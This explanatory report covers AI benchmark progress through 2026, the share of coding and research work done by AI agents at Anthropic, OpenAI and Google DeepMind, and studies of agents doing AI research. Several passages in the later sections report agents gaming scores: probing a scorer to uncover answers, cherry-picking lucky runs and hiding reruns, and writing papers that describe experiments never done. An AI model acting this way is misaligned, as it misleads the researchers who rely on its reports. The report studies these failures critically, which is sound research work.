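An investor reported perfect scores for four more models, but Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that AI agents graded those answers, whereas the contest's organisers graded the two Chinese entries.

AI went from silver to a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in two years, solving one more problem each year. A silver medallist is one of the best young mathematicians in the world, so this progress compares with the last few years of the climb in chess, not all 49 years. The maximum score is 42 points, so the contest can't measure any further improvement. University students' programming contests have a similar limit. At the main one, the ICPC, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems in 2025 and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder.

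Open research problems have no such ceiling. Husain's *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* (2026) reported that in June 2026 leading models still fell short of top mathematicians on First Proof, a test of research-level problems. By the end of July, however, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The conjecture states that in any network that stays connected if any one link is removed, one can choose a set of loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the 1970s, so on this problem the model did better than any person had, though a model that can do this can evidently still lose to the best mathematicians on other problems of the same general kind.

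### Why general ability has no single date

An AI that is far above people in some skills and below them in others reaches human level at a different time in each. Machines reached it in draughts in 1994, in chess in 2006 and in Go in 2017. But robots can do only 12 percent of real household tasks, according to a 2026 figure that Margondai and colleagues cite. Someone could therefore say that human-level AI arrived more than 30 years ago, by counting the first skill, or that it has not arrived, by requiring every skill. An average gives a date in between, which depends on the choice of skills and how much each one counts.

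The difficulty exists even within one skill. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, compares programs with eye doctors at spotting damage from diabetes. On average, the doctors caught 82 percent of cases and correctly cleared 95 percent of healthy eyes. The first program, in 1996, caught 88.4 percent but cleared only 83.5 percent. Google's program of 2016 caught 97.5 percent and cleared 93.4 percent at one of its settings. By the first measure the machine was ahead of the average doctor from the start, and by the second it was still slightly behind twenty years later. (Johnson puts the crossing at about ten years, but these dates are twenty years apart.)

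### Measuring the whole profile

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure general ability directly. They defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human intelligence tests, and scored each out of 10 points.

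| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

No ability can earn more than 10 points, so a model gets no credit for knowing more than any person. The total therefore shows how much of the human range an AI has yet to cover, but not how far it exceeds people in any ability. An AI could be far beyond people in nine abilities and still score 90 if it scored zero in the tenth.

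The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years, but three of the ten abilities did not improve at all. One was long-term memory storage, on which both models scored zero because they retained nothing new from one conversation to the next. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected to the equal weights, asking whether a system that can't retain anything should count as generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that an AI with a total of 90 and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommended publishing the whole profile along with the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads their definition strictly, as requiring parity in every ability. On that reading, AI reaches human level only when its slowest ability does, so a rising average is a poor guide to when that will happen.

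The models of 2026 seem to have no scores on this scale. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), from November, uses the same published figures. Google DeepMind has proposed a different scale in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). An AI and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests, and the AI's result in each of ten faculties would be the percentage of people it beats. Unlike the points of Hendrycks and colleagues, this would show where in the human range a model stands. The scale is so far only a proposal, illustrated with three imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that several faculties, including learning and attention, still lack good tests.

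### A puzzle test in 2026

The best available evidence on a weak ability in 2026 comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and must work out both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. If a person needs *p* actions to complete a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI scores (*p*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>, capped at 1. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore gets 25 percent. The person in the formula is the second best of ten first-time players, so an average player would also score below 100 percent.

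| Month in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100%, with a special test setup |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September score, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the December one. In nine months, models went from scoring almost nothing to the level of a good human player. GPT-5.6 Sol, which proved the cycle double cover conjecture, scored 7.8 percent.

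That score was low partly because the official test software discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had older material summarised, the same model scored 38.3 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A weakness in memory had lowered the model's reasoning score, and ordinary software could make up for much of that weakness.

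A high score on one test may also overstate a model's skill. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a private set of similar puzzles than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it may have trained the model on puzzles of that type.

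### Who did the improving

People made most of the improvements in all these cases. Programmers rewrote the chess programs for half a century while manufacturers supplied faster chips, and AI companies trained each new language model with more computing power and better methods. The durations therefore measure how quickly people can move machines through the human range. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cautions that these durations may be a poor guide if AI starts improving itself, because progress could then be much faster.

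Programs that learn by playing against themselves, such as AlphaGo Zero, are the closest to an exception, since some have passed the best human players within hours of starting from nothing. The forum post *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* does not count this as a fast crossing of the human range, because other programs had reached a weak human level decades earlier, but it allows that the speed of these programs may be more relevant to how quickly a future AI would pass people. They are relevant to a seed AI because a single system went all the way from nothing to beyond the best players, but researchers designed its method of learning and the program could not change it.

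The record is good evidence against a general barrier at human level, because machines have passed that level in skills as different as draughts and image recognition. It is weaker evidence about abilities that nobody can score quickly, such as research judgement. Most of the cases AI Impacts knows best are board games, and a list of skills in which machines have passed the human range leaves out those in which they got stuck. AI Impacts does mention one unfinished case, handling physical objects, in which it judged robots to be still at the slow and fumbling end of the human range.

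## What AI systems and people each do in AI laboratories

The leading AI companies now use AI agents for much of the work of improving AI. The agents write most of the code and monitor many of the training runs, while people decide what to work on and whether to accept the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published figures on this in 2026, but each counted different things.

*When AI builds itself*, a 2026 Anthropic report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how the company's staff came to use AI for coding. Until 2023, they wrote their own code. They then began asking chatbots for short pieces of code, which they pasted into their editors. In 2025 they got coding agents that could write and edit whole files. By 2026 the agents could also run the code and delegate hours of work to other agents.

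Favaro and Clark compare this with the way employees get harder tasks as they gain experience. A new employee might fix a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and has to work out a method. Senior staff decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude now does the first two kinds of work, but people still decide what to build.

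### Writing code

Anthropic estimates that AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The company counted the merged lines and traced as many as it could to Claude. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because it can't trace all of Claude's lines and because other automatic tools produced some of the rest. Its leaders have given estimates of 90 percent or more, but those include scripts and experimental code.

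AI generated 25 percent of new code at Google in October 2024, 50 percent by autumn 2025 and 75 percent in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, gives a similar figure for its own production code. It also found that agents handled 7.5 percent of proposed code changes entirely by themselves in April 2026 and 11.9 percent in September, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. In September, the other 88 percent or so still needed a person to steer the agent or contribute to the work.

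AI can write three quarters of the code and still complete only one in eight changes alone. If an agent writes 190 lines of a 200-line change and a person corrects the other ten, AI has written 95 percent of the change but has not completed it alone. The share of changes that AI completes alone is therefore a better measure of how far agents can work without people.

The agents write some code that nobody would otherwise have written. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Such projects raise AI's share of the code even if people write as much as before.

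### Reviewing code

Someone has to check code before it goes into use, and people can't read code as fast as agents can write it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and the company found that human review had become a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts. Suppose a change takes one engineer six hours to write and another two hours to review. If an agent does all the writing, the change still takes two hours of a person's time, so the same staff can produce at most four times as many changes. To go beyond that, they have to read less carefully or let AI do some of the reviewing.

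Anthropic now has another Claude model check proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before anyone merges them. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot's website. That is a useful result, because skilled engineers had missed those bugs. But engineers had also written the code, so the test is poor evidence of how well one copy of Claude catches another's mistakes. Anthropic also didn't report how often the reviewer objects to code that is fine, and each false alarm takes up an engineer's time.

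Code that is hard to follow takes longer to review. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed.

At Google DeepMind, people check every change before release. OpenAI's researchers have found that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Such mistakes are particularly dangerous in research code because a bug in the program that scores an experiment can make a bad idea look good, and the company may then use a lot of computing power on a larger version.

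### One task from request to merged code

Favaro and Clark give an example of how people and agents divide a job. A routine software upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers, and about two hours later Claude had found the cause and confirmed a fix. The company estimated that the work would normally have taken two to three days. The first four steps in the table come from that account. The rest are a plausible continuation based on how Anthropic reviews other changes.

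| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Decide that the crashes need fixing now | Engineer |
| Supply the error text and access to the computers | Engineer |
| Examine the running jobs and change one setting at a time until the crashes stop | Claude |
| Trace the fault to one obscure debugging option, reproduce the crash and confirm a fix | Claude |
| Write the permanent change, a test for it and an explanation | Claude |
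| Read the change for bugs and security flaws | A second Claude |
| Check that nobody needs the debugging option, then approve the change | Engineer |
| Merge the change, restart the jobs and watch for new crashes | Claude, with an engineer on call |

The engineer may spend only a few minutes on this, at the beginning and near the end. Claude could do so much of it alone partly because the goal was obvious and easy to check, since a job either crashes or keeps running. Before approving the fix, the engineer has to judge whether it will cause trouble for colleagues whose work Claude hasn't seen, which is harder to test.

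### How often the agents succeed

Anthropic counts the crash among its most open-ended tasks, in which the engineer doesn't know in advance what the answer will look like. Claude succeeded at 76 percent of these tasks in May 2026, up from 26 percent six months earlier. The figures come from staff sessions with Claude Code. Another Claude judged each session a success if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections.

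This method probably misses some failures. An engineer who overlooks a mistake won't correct it, and the second Claude may overlook it too. Staff also learn which tasks to give an agent, so the success rate can rise even if the model doesn't improve. These problems aren't enough to dismiss a rise of 50 points in six months, but the exact figure is less reliable than the trend.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) sorts research tasks by how long they would take a person. It reports that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks by themselves in October, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated during that time.

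OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. An AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded.

The November results vary greatly with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with others that TechRadar and iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026) took from the same report. Some categories are broader than others.

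| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Watching training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and someone has to notice if a machine fails or the model stops improving. An agent can watch for these problems day and night by comparing measurements with their expected values. Launching a run is probably harder because the data, software and hardware settings have to fit together, and one wrong setting can ruin the run. Code that serves models has to be very fast and work with a large existing system, so an agent can easily write something that runs but isn't good enough to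 use.

Researchers also ask agents questions they used to ask each other. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. In a small poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a 2024 model plus help from a mid-career engineer, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

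By October, OpenAI's agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. At their busiest, two thirds of researchers had at least four agents working at once. The workday figure measures how long the agents ran, so an agent that spends all night on a wrong approach adds as much to the total as one that spends the night on a successful one.

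### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit, tests models from different companies on the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

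*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*s*</sup>).

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *s* determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. If *s* is 1, the model completes 80 percent of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20 percent of tasks four times as long.

Most of the following values come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Anthropic cites the value for Claude Mythos Preview, and the newest value comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

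| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. Faisal puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year.

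The longest time horizons are very uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks and the test had too few hard tasks to show where it would fail. METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer tasks and some that required judgement. The models did worse on the judgement tasks than on coding, Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

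The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a consistent error in these times, as large as the usual difference between people, would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast the horizon is growing than of how long it is.

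A horizon of a week describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, and doesn't mean that the model can replace an employee for a week. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. The people METR timed were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knew the project would often need much less time.

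OpenAI's figures for its own work give a far shorter horizon. If its two October rates apply to typical tasks of three and six hours, METR's formula gives a horizon of about 2.4 hours, and agents would succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 17 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used more of the data, allowed for unclear or impossible requests, and got 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine for Google.

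Naam concludes that charts like METR's badly mislead people about what AI can do in real research, but much of the difference could come from how the two kinds of task are timed. He cites an estimate that an expert in the field may work up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, which would shrink a 40-hour task to four hours, fairly close to 2.4 hours. But Naam found that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The experts' greater speed can't easily explain this, because it should affect every month about equally. Researchers may have given the agents messier tasks as the models improved, or progress on tidy tasks may carry over only partly to real ones.

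### Designing experiments and choosing directions

People do most of the work that comes before an experiment. Anthropic found that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but was much worse at choosing goals. During a review of Anthropic that ended in October 2026, staff told METR that research advanced mainly with the help of AI, not through fully autonomous contributions by AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

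Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's newest model, also concludes that AI is automating some parts of research, "but humans remain involved". The company surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and found that people still played the key part in choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong. The respondents should know who chooses the directions, though they may not know everything that junior staff already leave to agents.

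OpenAI classified its agents' output by six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of their text and code. On its own, this is weak evidence that the agents do little planning, because a decision to drop a project can take one sentence while the project takes thousands of lines of code. But OpenAI also stated that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

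The company also asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, they credited people with every idea they named, though models had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, the researchers who worked on safety monitoring and the later stages of training again credited people with everything, but those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage, described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that Codex had supplied key insights. Another had come up with the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

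These are researchers' recollections of their own work, and people may remember their own part in a conversation better than the agent's. Most of the researchers still thought they were better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention. One pretraining researcher agreed, but had no confidence that this would last long.

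## Whether AI can choose and carry out research without people

Yudkowsky expected a young seed AI to improve only the parts of itself for which its programmers had supplied a clear measure of success. In 2026 several groups tested whether AI agents can do more. In some tests people chose the problem and how to score it, and the agents only had to raise the score. In others the agents had to decide what to try, what would count as evidence and when to give up.

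### Problems with a ready-made score

Anthropic's researchers reported a striking success in April 2026 on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, which is how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. People may face the same problem if they have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models. The teacher judged which of two chatbot answers was better, and a student with about eight times as many weights learned from these judgements, some of which were wrong. The score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered,

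(*s* − *w*)/(*c* − *w*),

where *w* is the teacher's accuracy, *s* is the accuracy of the student it trained, and *c* is the accuracy the student reaches when it learns from correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and recovered 97 percent. For example, if the teacher were right 60 percent of the time and a well-taught student 80 percent, the researchers' student would have reached 64.6 percent and the agents' student 79.4 percent. The agents ran for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

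The researchers were tuning old methods while the agents were free to invent new ones, so their tasks were not quite the same. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some abused this by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. They also trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. On a set of coding problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they needed no teacher. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. They used the chatbot answers for the main experiment because those were harder to cheat on.

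The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, which suggests it was more than a trick for one task. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. The researchers then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The model's score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspected their attempt was at fault, because they had tried only one simple way of getting the larger model's judgements.

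The researchers also made some of the choices about what to explore, giving each of the nine agents a different broad direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, applied the method in August to ten faults in language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, and had to improve scores on several safety tests at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. For deception, their best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had not trained for and to models more than four times as large. This is better evidence of transfer than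 the weak-to-strong study provided, although the models were still small.

Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests could already measure. For other problems, the available score may poorly reflect what people want. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a forum post about three projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that agents often raised the score without doing what the task was meant to accomplish, and sometimes cheated brazenly. Each project also produced a couple of hundred code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read them often came away with the wrong impression.

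### Inventing a training method

Agents can also do badly when they have a score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI, a research group, in which agents had to invent a method for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen that method. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used for training, and no internet access.

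On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and some of the gain came from changes outside the task's rules. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye estimated its share at 15 percent, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best ones. This raises the reported score even if the method is useless. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the true value. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them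 out. A company that relied on such agents would have to pay people to check every result.

Owen and Bye also tested two newer models, whose training data probably included the paper on the human method. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method from memory and got the highest score, but fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Both models probably knew a good idea but could not make it work as well as its inventors had, so a lack of ideas was not the agents' only problem.

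Agents did well on weak-to-strong supervision and badly on Epoch's test, although people supplied the goal and the score both times. One reason is that Wen and colleagues compared their agents with a week of tuning by two people, whereas Epoch compared its agents with a finished method good enough to publish. The weak-to-strong agents could also try many ideas, because each training run took less than two hours. Epoch has so far compared agents with only one human invention, and they might come closer to matching others.

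### Questions without a score

Many research questions have no numerical score that an agent can try to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles the data a model has learned from. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if they were submissions to a leading conference.

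Reviewers gave one paper 2 points out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. This surprised the project's collaborators, as 9 of the 11 who answered the question had expected endless errors. The agents' first ideas were also close to those of the original authors.

The agents followed up their ideas poorly. They tested them on small or artificial data sets, dropped them after the first bad result and settled for something weaker. On the question about personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. On the other question, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. One of the graders called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half of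 their Claude budget unspent.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, so bad advice does not explain the result. One reviewer, a separate agent that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats, although they needed to design a better experiment.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approaches. Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, helped lead the study, and they acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that their known position in this debate could have influenced it. They recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. The team also published the reviews and repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's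 own agent software, where it saw nearly all the same failures. The grades were so low that a moderate bias would not have changed the verdict.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test outside AI research. Ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. They also listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet, and the AI agents could read the list. About half the projects had no single number to improve. One of these was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate.

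Lee and colleagues found that none of the 135 papers written by nine agents met all the conditions. Of these, 114 failed on honesty alone, most often because the agent described work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Kirgis and colleagues had looked for misreported results in their agents' papers and found none, so agents do not always do this.

The standard was strict, since a paper failed if it missed a single condition. GPT-6 Astra did the grading, and its own papers passed the honesty check most often, 11 times out of 15, so it may have been lenient with itself. Such leniency would have raised the overall pass rate, yet no paper passed. The scientists had chosen the direction and written down what would count as success. The agents still had to make many smaller choices, such as which experiment would answer the question, and they often reduced the project's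 scope without saying so or accepted their own work too easily.

### Choosing between ideas

Other tests involve no experiments and measure only research judgement. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had strong preferences. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time.

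A model that guessed would score 60 percent or more about one time in 25, so Fable 5 probably has some of the researchers' judgement. But the test measures agreement with experts, and nobody has carried out all the proposals to see whether the experts were right.

In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models read research published up to 2025 in four fields and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with the papers people published in those fields in 2026. The models proposed much the same tasks and methods as people did, but rarely the same concrete approaches. This fits the findings of Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents also began in sensible directions but went wrong on the details.

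A match with published work is an imperfect measure of quality, because a brilliant idea that nobody else had would get no credit. To check, the researchers asked experts to rate proposals and papers without telling them which came from an AI. The experts rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chance of success. They gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, so most of the unusual ideas were probably weak. The comparison favours people, though, because they drop many bad ideas before they publish.

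Anthropic looked at smaller decisions about what to do next in the middle of a real research session. A model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time when the researcher had gone off on a known detour, but only about 20 percent of the time when the researcher had chosen well.

The 64 percent applies only to moments that Anthropic picked knowing that the researcher had gone wrong. If one decision in ten were a detour, the model's suggestion would be better in about 24 percent of all cases. More than two thirds of decisions would have to be detours for the model to do better than the researcher overall. A model could still be useful as a second opinion, but the researcher would have to recognise when to take its advice, which is hard because people usually don't know when they are on a detour.

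### Whether judgement will improve like other skills

Agents do best where people have supplied the goal and a score that is quick to compute. They do worse where improving the score takes a real invention, and worst where they have to decide what would answer a question. This describes the models of 2026, and judgement may improve in later models, as mathematics and puzzle games did after early language models were poor at them.

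Some evidence suggests that AI models' research judgement may be improving along with their other abilities. GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check of Lee and colleagues 11 times, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol passed it six times. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave agents a research task with a fixed score. It found large differences between models in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, though none invented a fundamentally new method. These differences would be a sign of improving judgement if better models chose better experiments. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a personal blog post, makes this argument from Anthropic's next-step test. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 made the better suggestion in 50 percent of cases and the more powerful Claude Mythos did so in 60 percent. These rates depend heavily on which moments Anthropic picked, but the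 difference between the models is still a sign of progress if both were tested on the same ones.

Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may not need taste, because a wide variety of ideas might work as well. An elegant idea can lose to a simple one in practice. Suppose that one in five of a researcher's ideas works and only one in twenty of an agent's. The researcher has a 67 percent chance of at least one success in five attempts, and the agent needs 22 attempts for the same chance. The extra attempts are a minor disadvantage when an experiment takes two hours on a small model, but 22 attempts are impractical when each occupies thousands of chips for weeks. The agents in their study also lacked variety until people assigned them different directions.

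Developers could also try to train judgement directly. Agents record every failed experiment, whereas people seldom publish theirs, and Wen and colleagues expect these records to help train later agents. A model could learn from them to predict which ideas will work. But the records will mostly cover small, quick experiments, and the disappointing trial on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that success on a small model may poorly predict success on a large one.

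For questions that no quick experiment can settle, the training would have to rely on someone's opinion. Experienced researchers agree only about three quarters of the time even on the clearest pairs in *TASTE*, so their opinions are a noisy guide. Kirgis and colleagues note that AI reviewers might be a better guide, because they criticised the agents' two papers for the right reasons. But both papers were bad, so the reviewers may reject everything. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that research that is hard to supervise will contain undetected systematic errors, whether people or agents trained on human data do it.

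Fable 5's 60 percent on *TASTE* suggests that a generally strong model can still have worse judgement than experts. But one score on a small test can't show whether judgement is improving, and most of the evidence of progress comes from tests that combine judgement with other skills. These results aren't enough to predict when agents will choose research as well as people do.

Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much progress at the leading AI companies depends on answering open-ended questions rather than raising well-defined scores. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI agents to bring quick gains in the speed and efficiency of AI systems, which are easy to measure, but doubt that this work alone could produce explosive progress.

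## Whether AI assistance has sped up AI progress

People at AI companies produce much more with AI than they did without it, but it is harder to tell how much faster this makes the models improve. Output, useful work and the pace of AI progress are easy to confuse. Output is what a person produces in a given time, such as lines of code. Useful work is how much that output advances the research. The pace of AI progress is how quickly new models become more capable. Output can rise eightfold while the pace of progress less than doubles.

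### How a large gain shrinks

Suppose AI makes 80 percent of a researcher's work ten times faster and leaves the other 20 percent unchanged. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 28, with 8 for the part that AI speeds up and 20 for the rest, so the researcher works about 3.6 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the gain could never exceed a factor of five, however fast AI made the 80 percent.

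People also do more of a task when it takes less effort. A researcher who can get a chart in a minute may ask for twenty, and the last few will probably add little, so output rises by more than useful work does.

Progress depends on experiments too, and these need chips as well as people. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of progress = *L*<sup>0.55</sup> × *C*<sup>0.45</sup>.

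Here *L* is how many times as fast the researchers work, and *C* is how many times as much computing power they have. Making four fifths of the work ten times faster would raise *L* to about 3.6. If *C* stayed at 1, progress would be only about twice as fast. The exponents are guesses, and the gain would be smaller if extra research work can't make up for a shortage of experiments.

### METR's trial with programmers

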